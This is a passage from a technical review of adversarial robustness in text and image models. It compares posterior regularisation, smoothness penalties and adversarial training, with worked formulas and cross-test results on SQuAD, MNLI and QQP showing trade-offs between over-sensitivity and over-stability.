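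On real images the conflict was milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network trained on spread attacks classified 71.0% of images correctly under such attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between spread and concentrated attacks for each image. A network trained on whichever attack was worse for each image reached 61.1%. Without any trade-off it could have reached 66.2%, the lower of the two scores that networks trained on one kind of attack achieved against that kind. Networks trained on several kinds of attack usually fell 5 to 10 points short of this no-trade-off level. The gap was larger on MNIST with three kinds of noise, where accuracy was only about 50%, partly because the network had learned to mask the gradients that the training attack relied on.

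These experiments show a drawback to resisting both families at once, not that defending against one makes a network more vulnerable to the other. The undefended CIFAR10 network scored 0% against both kinds of noise. The network trained on spread attacks scored about 19% against concentrated ones, as its reported average implies, so its training gave some protection against both. However, Tramèr and Boneh cite earlier work in which training on one family increased vulnerability to another.

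Not all of the shortfall is inevitable. They also trained a network on a mixture of spread noise and small rotations, which leave black areas at the edges of a photograph. A network could have matched the specialists' average by checking for the black areas and applying the appropriate specialist's method, but theirs did not learn to do this. An attacker can exploit a different weakness by combining families. On MNIST, one network's accuracy fell from 83.8% against the worse of noise or rotation to 62.6% against an attack that mixed smaller amounts of both.

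All of these changes preserve the label, so this trade-off is between two sources of over-sensitivity. The trade-off in the argument about distance is between over-sensitivity and over-stability. A method could face either trade-off without the other.

Work on images has not solved the multiple-attack problem. *Generalist++* (2025) lists it as a persistent difficulty of adversarial training and proposes a way to reduce it. *S2O* (2026) reports the best accuracy so far against three kinds of noise at once in one standard set-up. By definition, this score cannot exceed the model's accuracy against the most damaging of the three.

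The closest counterpart for text is *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which covers systems that rank search results and reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. Stronger training on word swaps consistently improved resistance to word swaps, but its relationship with resistance to inserted text was often weak or mixed. Sometimes stronger training went with lower resistance, as when an attacker added a sentence to a document to raise its rank. In reward models, however, training on inserted content also protected well against word swaps, better than training on shifted word vectors did. The kind of attack used in training can therefore matter a good deal, and training on either of two kinds may not protect equally well against the other.

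## What posterior regularisation rewards a model for

Posterior regularisation acts on the model's output probabilities, whereas adversarial training changes the input and keeps the label. Researchers use the name for two techniques with different aims. Constraint-based posterior regularisation pulls the model's probabilities towards the nearest ones that obey hand-written rules, such as "an answer about one decade should not come from a sentence about another". Smoothness regularisation uses no such rules and penalises any difference between the model's probabilities for an input and those for a slightly changed copy.

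The techniques share a name because both add a measure of the distance between two probability distributions to the training loss. They compare the model with different things, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the other.

### Rules as a set of permitted distributions

Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, set out the constraint-based technique to train models on text with few or no labels, rather than to defend against attacks. With so few labels, a model tends to capture "irrelevant but common correlations in the data" instead of the structure its designers care about, which is close to the problem of dataset artefacts.

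Ganchev and colleagues use the running example of a model that labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech. Nearly every sentence should contain a verb, but a simple model that chooses each label by looking at the previous one cannot represent this rule, because it would have to remember whether a verb had already occurred. They leave the model as it is and apply the rule to its posterior.

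To do so, they choose a numerical feature φ(x, y) of the input x and the output y, and a bound b. Q is then the set of all distributions q over outputs for which the average value of φ is at most b. For the verb rule, φ is minus the number of verbs and b is −1, so the average number of verbs must be at least one. The distance from the model's posterior p to this set is the distance to its nearest member:

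> KL(Q ‖ p) = the minimum over q in Q of Σ_y q(y) log[ q(y) / p(y|x) ]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training maximises the usual log-likelihood of the data minus this divergence.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to a labelling with no verb, 0.3 to one with a single verb, and 0.2 to one with two. The average number of verbs is 0.7, below the required 1. The nearest distribution with an average of 1 gives the three labellings probabilities of 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. The labelling with no verb still breaks the rule but keeps about a third of the probability, because the rule only has to hold on average. Ganchev and colleagues accept this because rules about averages keep the computation manageable.

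Training alternates between finding the permitted q nearest to the model's current posterior and adjusting the model's parameters, with q fixed, to give more probability to the outputs that are likely under q. Repeating these steps never lowers the objective. The trained model may still break the rules on new text, so for some tasks Ganchev and colleagues project its posterior onto Q again at test time and predict with q instead of p.

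### The formula for the corrected posterior

Strict rules cause trouble when they conflict or have exceptions. A softer version lets q break a rule at a price, and Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, used it to bring the technique to neural networks. Each rule l has a truth value r_l(x, y) between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and a confidence λ_l. A constant C sets the strength of all the rules together. The corrected posterior is the q that minimises

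> KL(q ‖ p) + C Σ_l λ_l (1 − E_q[ r_l(x, y) ])

where E_q is the average under q. The KL term keeps q close to the model, and the other term grows as q gives more probability to answers that break the rules. Written as a single sum over answers, the expression is

> Σ_y q(y) [ log q(y) − log p(y|x) + C Σ_l λ_l (1 − r_l(x, y)) ]

Now define a distribution q* by

> q*(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp( −C Σ_l λ_l (1 − r_l(x, y)) ) / Z

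where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that the bracket in the sum equals log q(y) − log q*(y|x) − log Z. The whole expression is therefore KL(q ‖ q*) − log Z. Since Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is smallest when its two arguments are equal, the solution is q = q*.

The "1" in each (1 − r) multiplies every answer by the same factor, which disappears into Z. With f for the score that a rule gives to an answer, the solution takes the form that Zhou and colleagues use for reading comprehension:

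> q*(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp( C Σ_l λ_l f_l(x, y) )

In other words, the correction multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on the rules, then rescales the results.

One rule that Hu and colleagues tested is that a review of the form "A but B", such as "slow at first but wonderful", should have the same sentiment as B. Let s be the network's probability that B on its own is positive. The rule's truth value is (1 + s)/2 for the answer "positive" and (2 − s)/2 for "negative". If s is 0.9, these values are 0.95 and 0.55. With C set to 6 and λ to 1, as Hu and colleagues had them, the correction then raises a 40% probability that the whole sentence is positive to 88%.

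The same trade-off is now standard in the training of chat models. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual objective for reinforcement learning, which is to maximise a reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the model before this stage. By the argument above, the ideal result is the earlier model's probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/λ), though a real network only approximates it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses a product of the same form to limit how often a language model gives risky outputs. In that paper, the "prior" is the model's own probabilities and the "posterior" is the product.

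### Moving the rules into the network

Calculating q* does not change the network. For that, Hu and colleagues use distillation, in which one model (the "student") learns to imitate the probabilities of another (the "teacher"). The student is the network, and the teacher is q*, which they recalculate from the student at every step. The loss has two parts:

> (1 − π) · loss against the true label + π · loss against q*

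The weight π starts at zero and rises during training, because correcting the guesses of an untrained network produces a poor teacher.

The network alone classified 87.2% of the sentences correctly on a standard set of film reviews, where about 15% of sentences contain the word "but". Applying the "but" rule only after training raised this to 87.9%. The student reached 88.8% without using the rule at test time and the teacher reached 89.3%, so most of the improvement was in the network's own weights.

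The results differed on their other task, finding names in text. A rule about which labels may follow one another raised the teacher's F1 score from 89.55 to 91.11, but the student reached only 89.80. The network predicted each label largely independently, so it could not easily learn a rule about pairs of labels.

When judging a constraint-based method as a defence, it matters whether its rules still operate at test time. If they do, the complete system may resist an attack even though the network inside it is as over-stable as before.

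### Rules for names, words and verbs

The rules of Zhou and colleagues all express one idea, that an answer should come from a sentence that matches the question. For each candidate answer, their system compares the question with the sentence containing the answer and produces three scores:

- The entity constraint compares people, places, dates and other named things. A pair with the same meaning counts +1 and a pair with different meanings counts −1.
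- The lexical constraint does the same for adjectives, adverbs and noun phrases, so that a question about the smallest city does not match a sentence about the largest.
- The predicate constraint compares the verbs. Zhou and colleagues found it hard to define when two sequences of verbs mean the same, so they trained a small network to produce the score.

The entity and lexical scores are weighted sums, and another small network sets the weights. Suppose the question is which city was the largest in America in the 1780s, and the candidate sentence says that New York has been the largest city in America since the 1790s. The pair "America" and "America" counts +1, and the pair "1780s" and "1790s" counts −1. With equal weights the score is zero and the rule has no effect, even though the wrong date is enough to make the answer wrong. The network therefore has to learn to give the mismatch more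 weight than the match.

Suppose it has learned this, so that New York scores −1 and Philadelphia scores +1, with Cλ = 1. The network wrongly favours New York because the dates are similar, giving it a probability of 0.7 and Philadelphia 0.3.

| Candidate | Network's probability | Score | Factor | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.7 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.258 | 0.24 |
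| Philadelphia | 0.3 | +1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.76 |

The correction that fixed this over-stable error can fix an over-sensitive one in the same way. If the question mentions "the nineties of the 18th century" and the network wrongly gives Philadelphia a probability of 0.6 and New York 0.4, New York now scores +1 and Philadelphia −1, which raises the probability of New York to 0.83. The system checks each question against the passage and never compares the changed question with the original, so it has no built-in bias towards keeping or changing an answer.

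However, the correction has a limited effect. Scores of −1 and +1 change the odds between two answers by a factor of e², about 7.4, so a network that gave New York a probability above 88% would still answer New York after the correction. Over-stable networks are often very confident.

Zhou and colleagues' formula keeps rewarding higher scores even after the average score reaches zero, so it is also not quite a projection onto a set of permitted distributions. If the rule only required an average score of at least zero, a projection would choose the nearest permitted distribution, which gives each city 0.5. The formula shifts the probabilities further than that.

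They train the system as follows:

1. Train the reading network on labelled questions in the usual way.
2. For each batch of examples, calculate q* from the network's probabilities and the current scores.
3. Update the network to give more probability to the true answer. A second term, with a weight of only 0.005, rewards agreement with q*.
4. Update the small scoring networks so that the combined score CΣλf approaches +1 for true answers and for sentences reworded without a change of meaning, and −1 for irrelevant sentences and those whose meaning has changed.
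5. Adjust the confidences λ so that q* gives more probability to the true answers, and return to step 2.

The loop adapts a method from *Deep Neural Networks with Massive Learned Knowledge* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2016) that learns rules and their confidences together with the network. The loop's final output is q*, so the rules still apply at test time. Because the weight is 0.005, the network itself learns mostly from the labels. Zhou and colleagues report that the system improves on both directions of error, but the network itself may still confuse decades.

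### Where the rules stop

Zhou and colleagues use a fixed procedure to decide which pairs of words match. They discard pairs of different grammatical types and pairs whose surrounding words have too little in common, then look up the rest in two databases: WordNet, a dictionary of relations between words, and ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts. Two items match if they are identical, if WordNet lists them as synonyms, or if ConceptNet lists one as a kind of the other ("is a") or as "related to" it. Antonyms count as different, as do pairs such as "possible" and "impossible" and any two names or dates that the procedure has not matched.

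Because of this last default, gaps in the databases lead to over-sensitivity. If neither database links a name to its paraphrase, the pair scores −1, and the correction pushes the model away from a right answer. The "related to" test can instead leave over-stable errors in place, since related things can differ in the way that matters. If ConceptNet listed two neighbouring decades as related, for example, the rule would treat them as the same date.

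Zhou and colleagues examined 100 of the system's remaining errors by hand. In 28, the software had missed basic words such as verbs and adjectives, so there was nothing to compare. In 31, it had failed to treat a phrase such as "15 June 1520" as a single item and compared the wrong pairs. In 12, it had the right pair but got the relation between them wrong. They attributed only the other 29 to the model. Better text-processing tools would reduce the first two groups, but longer word lists would help mainly with the third.

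Even a perfect word list has limits, because some changes of meaning do not alter the answer. In Chen and colleagues' example about the weather, an antonym rule would wrongly require a new label. Rules about word pairs also do not address artefacts such as the length of a hypothesis, which would need a separate rule. They are better suited to distracting sentences, which mislead a model when it fails to compare phrases such as "Super Bowl XXXIII" and "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

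Some constraints do not concern changes to the input. In *Event Knowledge Incorporation with Posterior Regularization for Event-Centric Question Answering*, Lu, Pergola and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to questions about the causes and order of events. Their constraint gives a score of +1 to a sentence that contains an answer event and −1 to any other. During training, annotations mark the events, and a classifier learns to predict the score so that the system can later work without them. For models that select words from the passage, the correction again multiplies the model's probability by the exponential of the score.

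This directs the model where to look for an answer, which may help accuracy, but it doesn't specify which changes should alter the answer. When Lu and colleagues tried to correct the word probabilities of a model that writes free-form answers, training became unstable, so they added a separate penalty to the loss instead. The simple formula is easiest to use with a short list of candidates to score.

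### Smoothness as a comparison with a changed copy

Smoothness regularisation avoids word lists altogether. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, write its objective as

> minimise over θ: L(f(x), y) + α R(f(x), f(x + ε))

Here f(x) is the model's posterior for an input x with label y, L is the ordinary loss, and ε is a small shift of the word vectors. R measures how far apart the posteriors f(x) and f(x + ε) are, and α sets its weight. In adversarial training, by contrast, the loss on the shifted input, L(f(x + ε), y), depends on the label.

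Because R does not depend on the label y, it can be computed on unlabelled text. Adversarial training penalises a model for being wrong on the shifted input, but R is zero for a model that is wrong in the same way on both copies, so only L trains the model to predict the correct label.

Cheng and colleagues show that three existing methods fit this framework, differing in how they choose ε and measure the distance.

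The simplest method draws the noise ε at random and penalises the divergence between the two posteriors. This makes the model steadier in typical directions, but it may rarely sample the direction in which the model is most sensitive.

**Virtual adversarial training.** This method, which Miyato and colleagues also applied to text, looks for the worst direction:

> R = the maximum over ‖ε‖ ≤ c of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + ε) )

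An implementation can start the search at a small random shift from x, calculate the gradient of the divergence there, and move in that direction. It cannot start at x itself, because the divergence there is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction to move in.

**Jacobian regularisation.** The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives showing how fast each output probability changes with each number in the input. For a small input shift ε, the posterior changes by about Jε, so the squared change is at most ‖ε‖² times the sum of the squared entries of J. Jacobian regularisation penalises that sum directly and needs no noise.

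Jacobian regularisation and virtual adversarial training are closely related, since both limit how strongly the model reacts to a small shift in any direction. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of the total change in the probabilities is at most twice the KL divergence. If the worst KL divergence within a small distance is low, the Jacobian cannot be very steep in any direction.

### One penalty with many names

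The KL divergence is one of a family called f-divergences. For posteriors with probabilities f_i(x) and f_i(x + ε), Cheng and colleagues define them as

> D_g = Σ_i f_i(x) · g( f_i(x + ε) / f_i(x) )

where g is a convex function with g(1) = 0. Taking g(t) = t log t gives a KL divergence, and g(t) = −log t gives the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Other choices give the squared Hellinger distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Cheng and colleagues tested all three kinds.

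For small shifts, however, these are nearly the same. If δ_i is the change in the probability of answer i, then

> D_g ≈ (g″(1) / 2) · Σ_i δ_i² / f_i(x)

There is no first-order term because probabilities sum to 1, so their changes cancel. The choice of g affects only the constant g″(1). *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Jamoussi and Kountouris, 2026) interprets the formula as a penalty on local sensitivity and notes that it gives no basis for preferring one divergence over another.

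The constant is 1 for KL and 1/4 for Jensen–Shannon, so under this approximation a Jensen–Shannon penalty with weight 4 is the same as a KL penalty with weight 1. Cheng and colleagues tried weights of 1, 4 and 10, so some of the differences they found between divergences may be due to the strength of the penalty.

Jamoussi and Kountouris tested the effect of penalty strength on four image datasets, using a skewed version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence with a parameter that changes the constant. They masked 2% of each input and compared the posteriors before and after. Accuracy was best at or near the setting with the largest constant. This is consistent with a stronger penalty helping, but they measured performance on ordinary test images, where a model could do well and still ignore changes that alter the right answer.

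Dividing by f_i(x) weights the penalty by confidence, which plain Jacobian regularisation does not do. The penalty for a change of a tenth of a percentage point is about 25 times as large at (0.99, 0.01) as at (0.5, 0.5), because the change is large relative to a probability of 0.01. The penalty therefore allows little change in answers to which the model gives a probability near zero.

Posterior regularisation penalises changes in a classifier's output probabilities when its input changes slightly. A network can reduce this penalty by changing its scores less, or by becoming more confident while its scores change just as much. The second route works because the last step converts scores into probabilities, and in a confident model even a sizeable change in the scores barely moves the probabilities. For two answers, the penalty for a given small change in the log-odds is proportional to p(1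 − p), where p is the probability of either answer, so it is about 25 times smaller at (0.99, 0.01) than at (0.5, 0.5). Reducing the penalty through confidence alone does nothing to make the network's reasoning more reliable.

### What smoothness cannot reward

The objective has no term for whether a change to the question alters its meaning. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to New York and 0.1 to Philadelphia for one question, and we then change the question. The table shows the KL penalty for four outcomes, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

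| Right answer after the change | Posterior after the change | Outcome | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | (0.9, 0.1) | Correct | 0 |
| New York | (0.2, 0.8) | Over-sensitive | 1.15 |
| Philadelphia | (0.2, 0.8) | Correct | 1.15 |
| Philadelphia | (0.9, 0.1) | Over-stable | 0 |

The penalty of 1.15 is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), and it is the same whether the model was right or wrong to switch. Other divergences give different penalties, but they also ignore whether the switch was right. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the same posteriors is 0.28. It can never exceed 0.69, so it penalises large changes less, whether or not they are justified.

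Labels can counteract the penalty. Suppose the training data contain both questions with their correct answers, and the model gives each correct answer the same probability a. If the penalty compares the two questions, the total loss is −2 ln a + α(2a − 1) ln[a/(1 − a)]. This is lowest when a is about 0.67 for α = 1, and about 0.52 for α = 10. The model would still answer both questions correctly, but with little confidence. If the changed question had no label, nothing in the objective would counteract the penalty's push towards the old answer.

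This example shows the direction of the incentive but exaggerates its effect in practice, because Cheng and colleagues never compare two such questions. They add noise of length 0.001 to each word's vector, far less than the distance between the vectors of two different words. Noise that small leaves "1790s" recognisable, so the right answer does not change. The penalty makes the posterior nearly constant in a tiny region around each training input, but the posterior can still change sharply further away, at "1780s" or at a synonym.

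Any effect on word swaps is therefore indirect. As with adversarial training, some of the stability may spread to larger changes, which would reduce over-sensitivity to synonyms but might increase over-stability to antonyms and changed dates. The objective does not determine how far the stability extends, so this has to be measured.

Like synonym training, the penalty does not discourage a model from relying on artefacts such as the word "not" or hypothesis length. Because the noise changes no words, it does not discourage reliance on word overlap either. Yet Cheng and colleagues report better scores than ordinary training on both HANS and the distracting sentences, so the penalty's indirect effects can evidently be useful.

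Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for training language models to be consistent across related inputs. Their distinction between invariance and equivariance clarifies how the techniques differ. A model is *invariant* to a change g if its answer stays the same, f(g(x)) = f(x). It is *equivariant* if its answer changes correspondingly, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the change the answer should undergo. The paper lists constraint-based posterior regularisation among the ways to train for either property.

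Smoothness regularisation can reward only invariance. It needs no knowledge of language and applies to any input, labelled or not, but it penalises every change in the model's output, including correct ones. Constraints can also reward equivariance, so they can act both against changing an answer that should stay the same and against keeping one that should change. Someone must then supply g′, or a rule that implies it. This is fairly easy for a changed date, because the rule only has to detect that the dates differ and the passage supplies the new answer. It is much harder for a rewritten premise in NLI, where the same word swap may reverse the label in one sentence and leave it unchanged in another.

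## Experiments that train on one direction of error and test on the other

A training objective shows which way a defence pushes a model, but researchers need cross-tests to measure how far the effect spreads. In a cross-test, they train a model on one kind of changed input and test it on another. If training against synonym swaps makes a model more likely to overlook antonyms, the two directions of error trade off, at least for that model and those swaps.

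### Moving the distracting sentence

In an early experiment, Jia and Liang found that training on one version of an attack gave little protection against another. They ran the automatic steps of AddSent on the SQuAD training set, without the crowd workers' corrections, and trained a reading network called BiDAF on the original and altered passages together. Its F1 score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and it lost only 0.7 points on normal questions. They then changed the attack to put the distracting sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end, and to take the fake answers from a new list, so that the fake person was Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. On this version, called AddSentMod, the retrained network scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 after ordinary training. Apparently it had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

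Training had given the network a new artefact to rely on, because the last sentence of an altered passage never contained the answer. This was not a trade-off between over-sensitivity and over-stability, since the right answer stays the same in both versions.

Wang and Bansal (2018) removed that artefact in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. Their procedure, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distracting sentence at a random position and picks the fake answer at random from all SQuAD answers of the same type. They trained a stronger successor to BiDAF on data with a fifth of the examples altered. The table gives the model's F1 scores.

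| Training data | Normal questions | Distractor at end (AddSent) | Distractor at start | Distractor at random position | New names, at start (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The position of the distractors mattered much more than the variety of fake answers. When every training distractor came at the start, the model scored 79.8 on test distractors at the start and 60.2 on those at the end. With random positions and the old fixed list of fake answers, the model still scored 73.7 on AddSentMod, about three points less than with varied answers.

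Wang and Bansal also gave the model two extra inputs for each word, marking whether the other text (the passage or the question) contained a synonym or an antonym of it. After ordinary training, these markers raised the AddSent score by only about two points, to 44.6. After training with varied distractors, they raised it from 77.0 to 78.9 and recovered the point lost on normal questions. The gain after ordinary training was probably small because overlooking an antonym rarely causes a wrong answer on ordinary SQuAD questions, so the model has little opportunity to learn to use the markers.

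Training on shifted word vectors can also help, even though it involves no distracting sentences. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports that this training raised RoBERTa's F1 on AddSent and its one-sentence variant by about 5%. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) concludes that such training improves generalisation but is not designed to resist examples built with human knowledge.

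### Two kinds of altered question

Zhou and colleagues ran the first full cross-test for reading comprehension. Their dataset, SQuAD-Adv, has 120,280 training examples and 23,603 test examples of three kinds. The original examples come from SQuAD. The "semantic different" examples are AddSent passages and questions with no answer in the passage. The researchers made the "semantic equivalent" examples by replacing adjectives, adverbs and noun phrases with synonyms, either in the question or in the sentence that contains the answer.

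They trained R-Net and MemReader, two strong networks from before BERT, and BERT itself. The table gives F1 scores on the two kinds of altered example, labelled "different" and "equivalent". "With constraints" means the system also corrects its answers using rules about matching names, words and verbs.

| Training data | R-Net, different | R-Net, equivalent | MemReader, different | MemReader, equivalent | BERT, different | BERT, equivalent |
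|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 37.9 | 65.1 | 41.9 | 67.0 | 48.8 | 73.1 |
| Different only | 65.1 | 51.7 | 69.9 | 52.0 | 77.8 | 26.4 |
| Different only, with constraints | 71.8 | 67.5 | 74.5 | 68.4 | 86.1 | 66.1 |
| Equivalent only | 33.4 | 67.9 | 35.5 | 69.1 | 48.8 | 79.9 |
| Equivalent only, with constraints | 49.5 | 69.1 | 55.9 | 69.9 | 77.2 | 85.9 |
| All three kinds | 65.6 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
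| All three kinds, with constraints | 70.8 | 69.8 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 80.8 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that adversarial training repairs one problem and worsens the other. The second row strongly supports this. After training on "different" examples alone, every model did much worse on synonym swaps than after ordinary training, and BERT's score fell from 73.1 to 26.4. With the constraints, BERT reached 66.1, still seven points below its score after ordinary training.

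The reverse test only partly supports the claim. Training on synonym swaps alone lowered R-Net's score on the "different" examples by 4.5 points and MemReader's by 6.4, but BERT's score stayed at 48.8.

When trained on all three kinds of example, BERT, the strongest model, rose from 73.1 to 76.5 on synonym swaps and gained 35 points on the "different" examples. This contradicts the claim by Zhou and colleagues that adversarial training can't balance the two problems. They argue this from MemReader's scores and say that their statements also hold for the other two base models. MemReader did fall from 67.0 to 63.6 on synonym swaps, and R-Net lost two points.

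Even the older models' losses may not be a sign of over-sensitivity. MemReader's score on unaltered questions fell from 76.5 to 69.3, a larger drop than on synonym swaps. The gap between the two scores, which is a fairer measure of how much the swaps themselves hurt, narrowed from 9.5 points to 5.7. R-Net's gap narrowed from 9.8 to 5.3 and BERT's from 9.6 to 2.5. So after mixed training the swaps hurt all three models less, although two of the models had become worse at reading comprehension overall.

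### What the collapse to 26.4 measures

The pool of "different" examples mixes two directions of error, but the published scores cover only part of it. Zhou and colleagues mention in a footnote that most models learned to choose the "unanswerable" option, so they evaluated only on "different" examples that have an answer. Those should be the AddSent passages, since the rest of the pool is unanswerable by construction. AddSent leaves the right answer unchanged, so both columns of the table measure over-sensitivity, one to distracting sentences and the other to synonyms.

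The footnote also suggests a reason for BERT's collapse. In a training set made up only of "different" examples, all the passages with a distracting sentence have an answer, and no others do. A model could fit these data by looking for a sentence that doesn't belong and choosing "unanswerable" when there is none. It would then do well on the AddSent items and fail on synonym swaps, whose passages have no such sentence. BERT, the most capable of the three models, scores highest on AddSent and lowest on synonym swaps, which would be expected if it had learned this rule best. Nobody has checked this directly, which would only require counting how often BERT answered "unanswerable" on the synonym items.

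If this explanation is right, the most striking number in the cross-test comes from an artefact of how the training set was built, much like the last-sentence rule that BiDAF learned. The result would still be a good reason not to train on only one kind of altered example, but it would provide little evidence about whether resisting one direction of error causes the other.

### Whether the constraints had an advantage

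The constraints improved every score in the table, often by a lot, but they may work less well outside this dataset because they, in effect, check for the edits that produced the test items. They look words up in WordNet and ConceptNet, and treat unmatched names and dates as different. The synonym items contain swapped adjectives, adverbs and noun phrases, which the lexical constraint compares. AddSent builds its sentences from WordNet antonyms and from names and numbers close to the original ones.

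Zhou and colleagues' comparison of the three rules adds to the suspicion. Trained on all three kinds of example without constraints, MemReader scored 63.6 on synonym swaps. The two rules that look things up each raised this score when used alone, the lexical rule to 66.8 and the entity rule to 66.3. The verb rule, which uses a small trained network instead of a word list, gave 63.3 on its own and lowered the score on "different" examples from 69.0 to 66.3.

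However, access to linguistic information alone did not produce the full gain. Zhou and colleagues also trained versions of R-Net and MemReader that received grammatical and entity labels as extra inputs. With these labels, MemReader scored 65.6 on synonym swaps, four points lower than with the constraints. A label such as "date" describes one word, whereas a rule compares two and can detect that "1780s" and "1790s" differ. The constraints also raised BERT's score on unaltered questions from 79.0 back to 82.8, the level of ordinary training. Overlap between the rules and the test edits cannot explain this improvement, because these questions contained no edits.

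In their error analysis, most of the remaining failures came from the steps that extract and compare words. For example, the software never compared "history" with "historical", because one is a noun and the other an adjective, and it failed to recognise "Doctor Who" as a name. Paraphrases written by people often change word classes and sentence structure. The constraints would probably help less on such paraphrases than they did here, and a test set of human-written paraphrases would be the fairest comparison with adversarial training.

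### Synonyms against antonyms

Chen and colleagues tested the two directions more cleanly. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. Their synonym attack searches for replacements that change the model's answer, and their antonym attack searches for a single replacement that leaves it unchanged. They used the antonym attack only where an antonym is likely to change the correct answer, which excluded neutral pairs in MNLI. It also excluded non-duplicates in QQP, because swapping in an antonym is unlikely to make two different questions equivalent.

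The table gives attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better. SAFER trains on random synonym replacements, and A2T on replacements chosen to mislead the model. BAT is Chen and colleagues' method, and the table shows the better of its two versions.

| Model and task | Attack | Ordinary training | A2T | SAFER | BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | Synonym | 36.6 | 21.7 | 10.6 | 25.7 |
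| BERT, MNLI | Antonym | 57.5 | 56.5 | 63.3 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | Synonym | 30.9 | 19.8 | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | Antonym | 55.9 | 56.8 | 67.2 | 33.0 |
| BERT, QQP | Synonym | 21.2 | 14.7 | 4.8 | 15.7 |
| BERT, QQP | Antonym | 44.9 | 36.3 | 50.1 | 16.2 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | Synonym | 18.9 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 16.9 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | Antonym | 40.5 | 42.4 | 46.1 | 13.0 |

SAFER greatly reduced over-sensitivity to synonyms but increased over-stability to antonyms in every case. The same happened with BERT on two other datasets. The success rate of antonym attacks rose from 69.9% to 72.1% on SNLI, and from 67.8% to 77.2% on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset where results varied more between runs. BERT's accuracy on unaltered MNLI pairs hardly changed (84.0% before, 83.8% after), so checking only ordinary accuracy and synonym attacks would not have revealed the increase in over-stability.

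A2T shows almost no such trade-off. On MNLI, antonym success fell by one point for BERT and rose by one point for RoBERTa. On QQP, it fell by nearly nine points for BERT. The evidence for a trade-off is therefore about SAFER rather than adversarial training in general, since A2T is the more typical form. Chen and colleagues report that both methods leave models more vulnerable to antonyms, but compared with ordinary training, this holds for A2T only with RoBERTa, and by less than two points.

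The difference may arise because SAFER protects more strongly against synonym attacks. On MNLI, A2T lowered the success rate of these attacks on BERT by about 15 points, and SAFER lowered it by 26. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the batch size, the number of examples the model sees before each update. Smaller batches made SAFER's models more resistant to synonym attacks and more vulnerable to antonym attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models had overfitted to the synonym examples. The test also somewhat overstates SAFER's advantage on synonyms, because the attack draws on the same kind of synonym list that SAFER trains on.

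Chen and colleagues repeated the test with negation, adding "not" to a verb or removing it. As SAFER training went on, QQP models became more likely to miss the change, but MNLI models showed no significant trade-off. The negation artefact could explain why the MNLI models passed this test of over-stability. A model that associates "not" with contradiction will switch from "entailment" to "contradiction" when someone adds "not", which is usually correct, and SAFER training does nothing to discourage this association. QQP may not have the same link between negation and the label. Repeating the test after removing the artefact from the training data could check this conjecture.

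### A loss for both directions

BAT, short for Balanced Adversarial Training, adds antonym examples to training and needs no new labels for them. It works on the network's internal representation of a text, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the answer. For each input x, the method makes a copy x_s with synonyms swapped in and a copy x_a with an antonym. It then pulls the first copy towards x and pushes the second away. With d for the distance between two representations, which runs from 0 to 1, the "pairwise" version minimises

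> ordinary loss + α d(x, x_s) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_a))

The constants α and β set the strength of the pull and the push, and the push stops once the antonym copy is at least a margin m away. The "triplet" version only asks that the antonym copy be further away than the synonym copy, by at least m:

> ordinary loss + λ max(0, d(x, x_s) − d(x, x_a) + m)

Suppose m is 1 and the synonym copy lies at distance 0.3 and the antonym copy at 0.1, when the synonym copy should be the closer one. The triplet term is then 0.3 − 0.1 + 1 = 1.2. If training moves the copies to 0.1 and 0.8 respectively, the term falls to 0.1 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.3.

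Chen and colleagues got their best results with margins near 1. Since no distance exceeds 1, the push never stops at that setting, and the triplet term is the pairwise term with equal weights for both copies. That may be why the two versions perform similarly on MNLI, where BERT's antonym success was 35.5% with the pairwise term and 34.3% with the triplet term.

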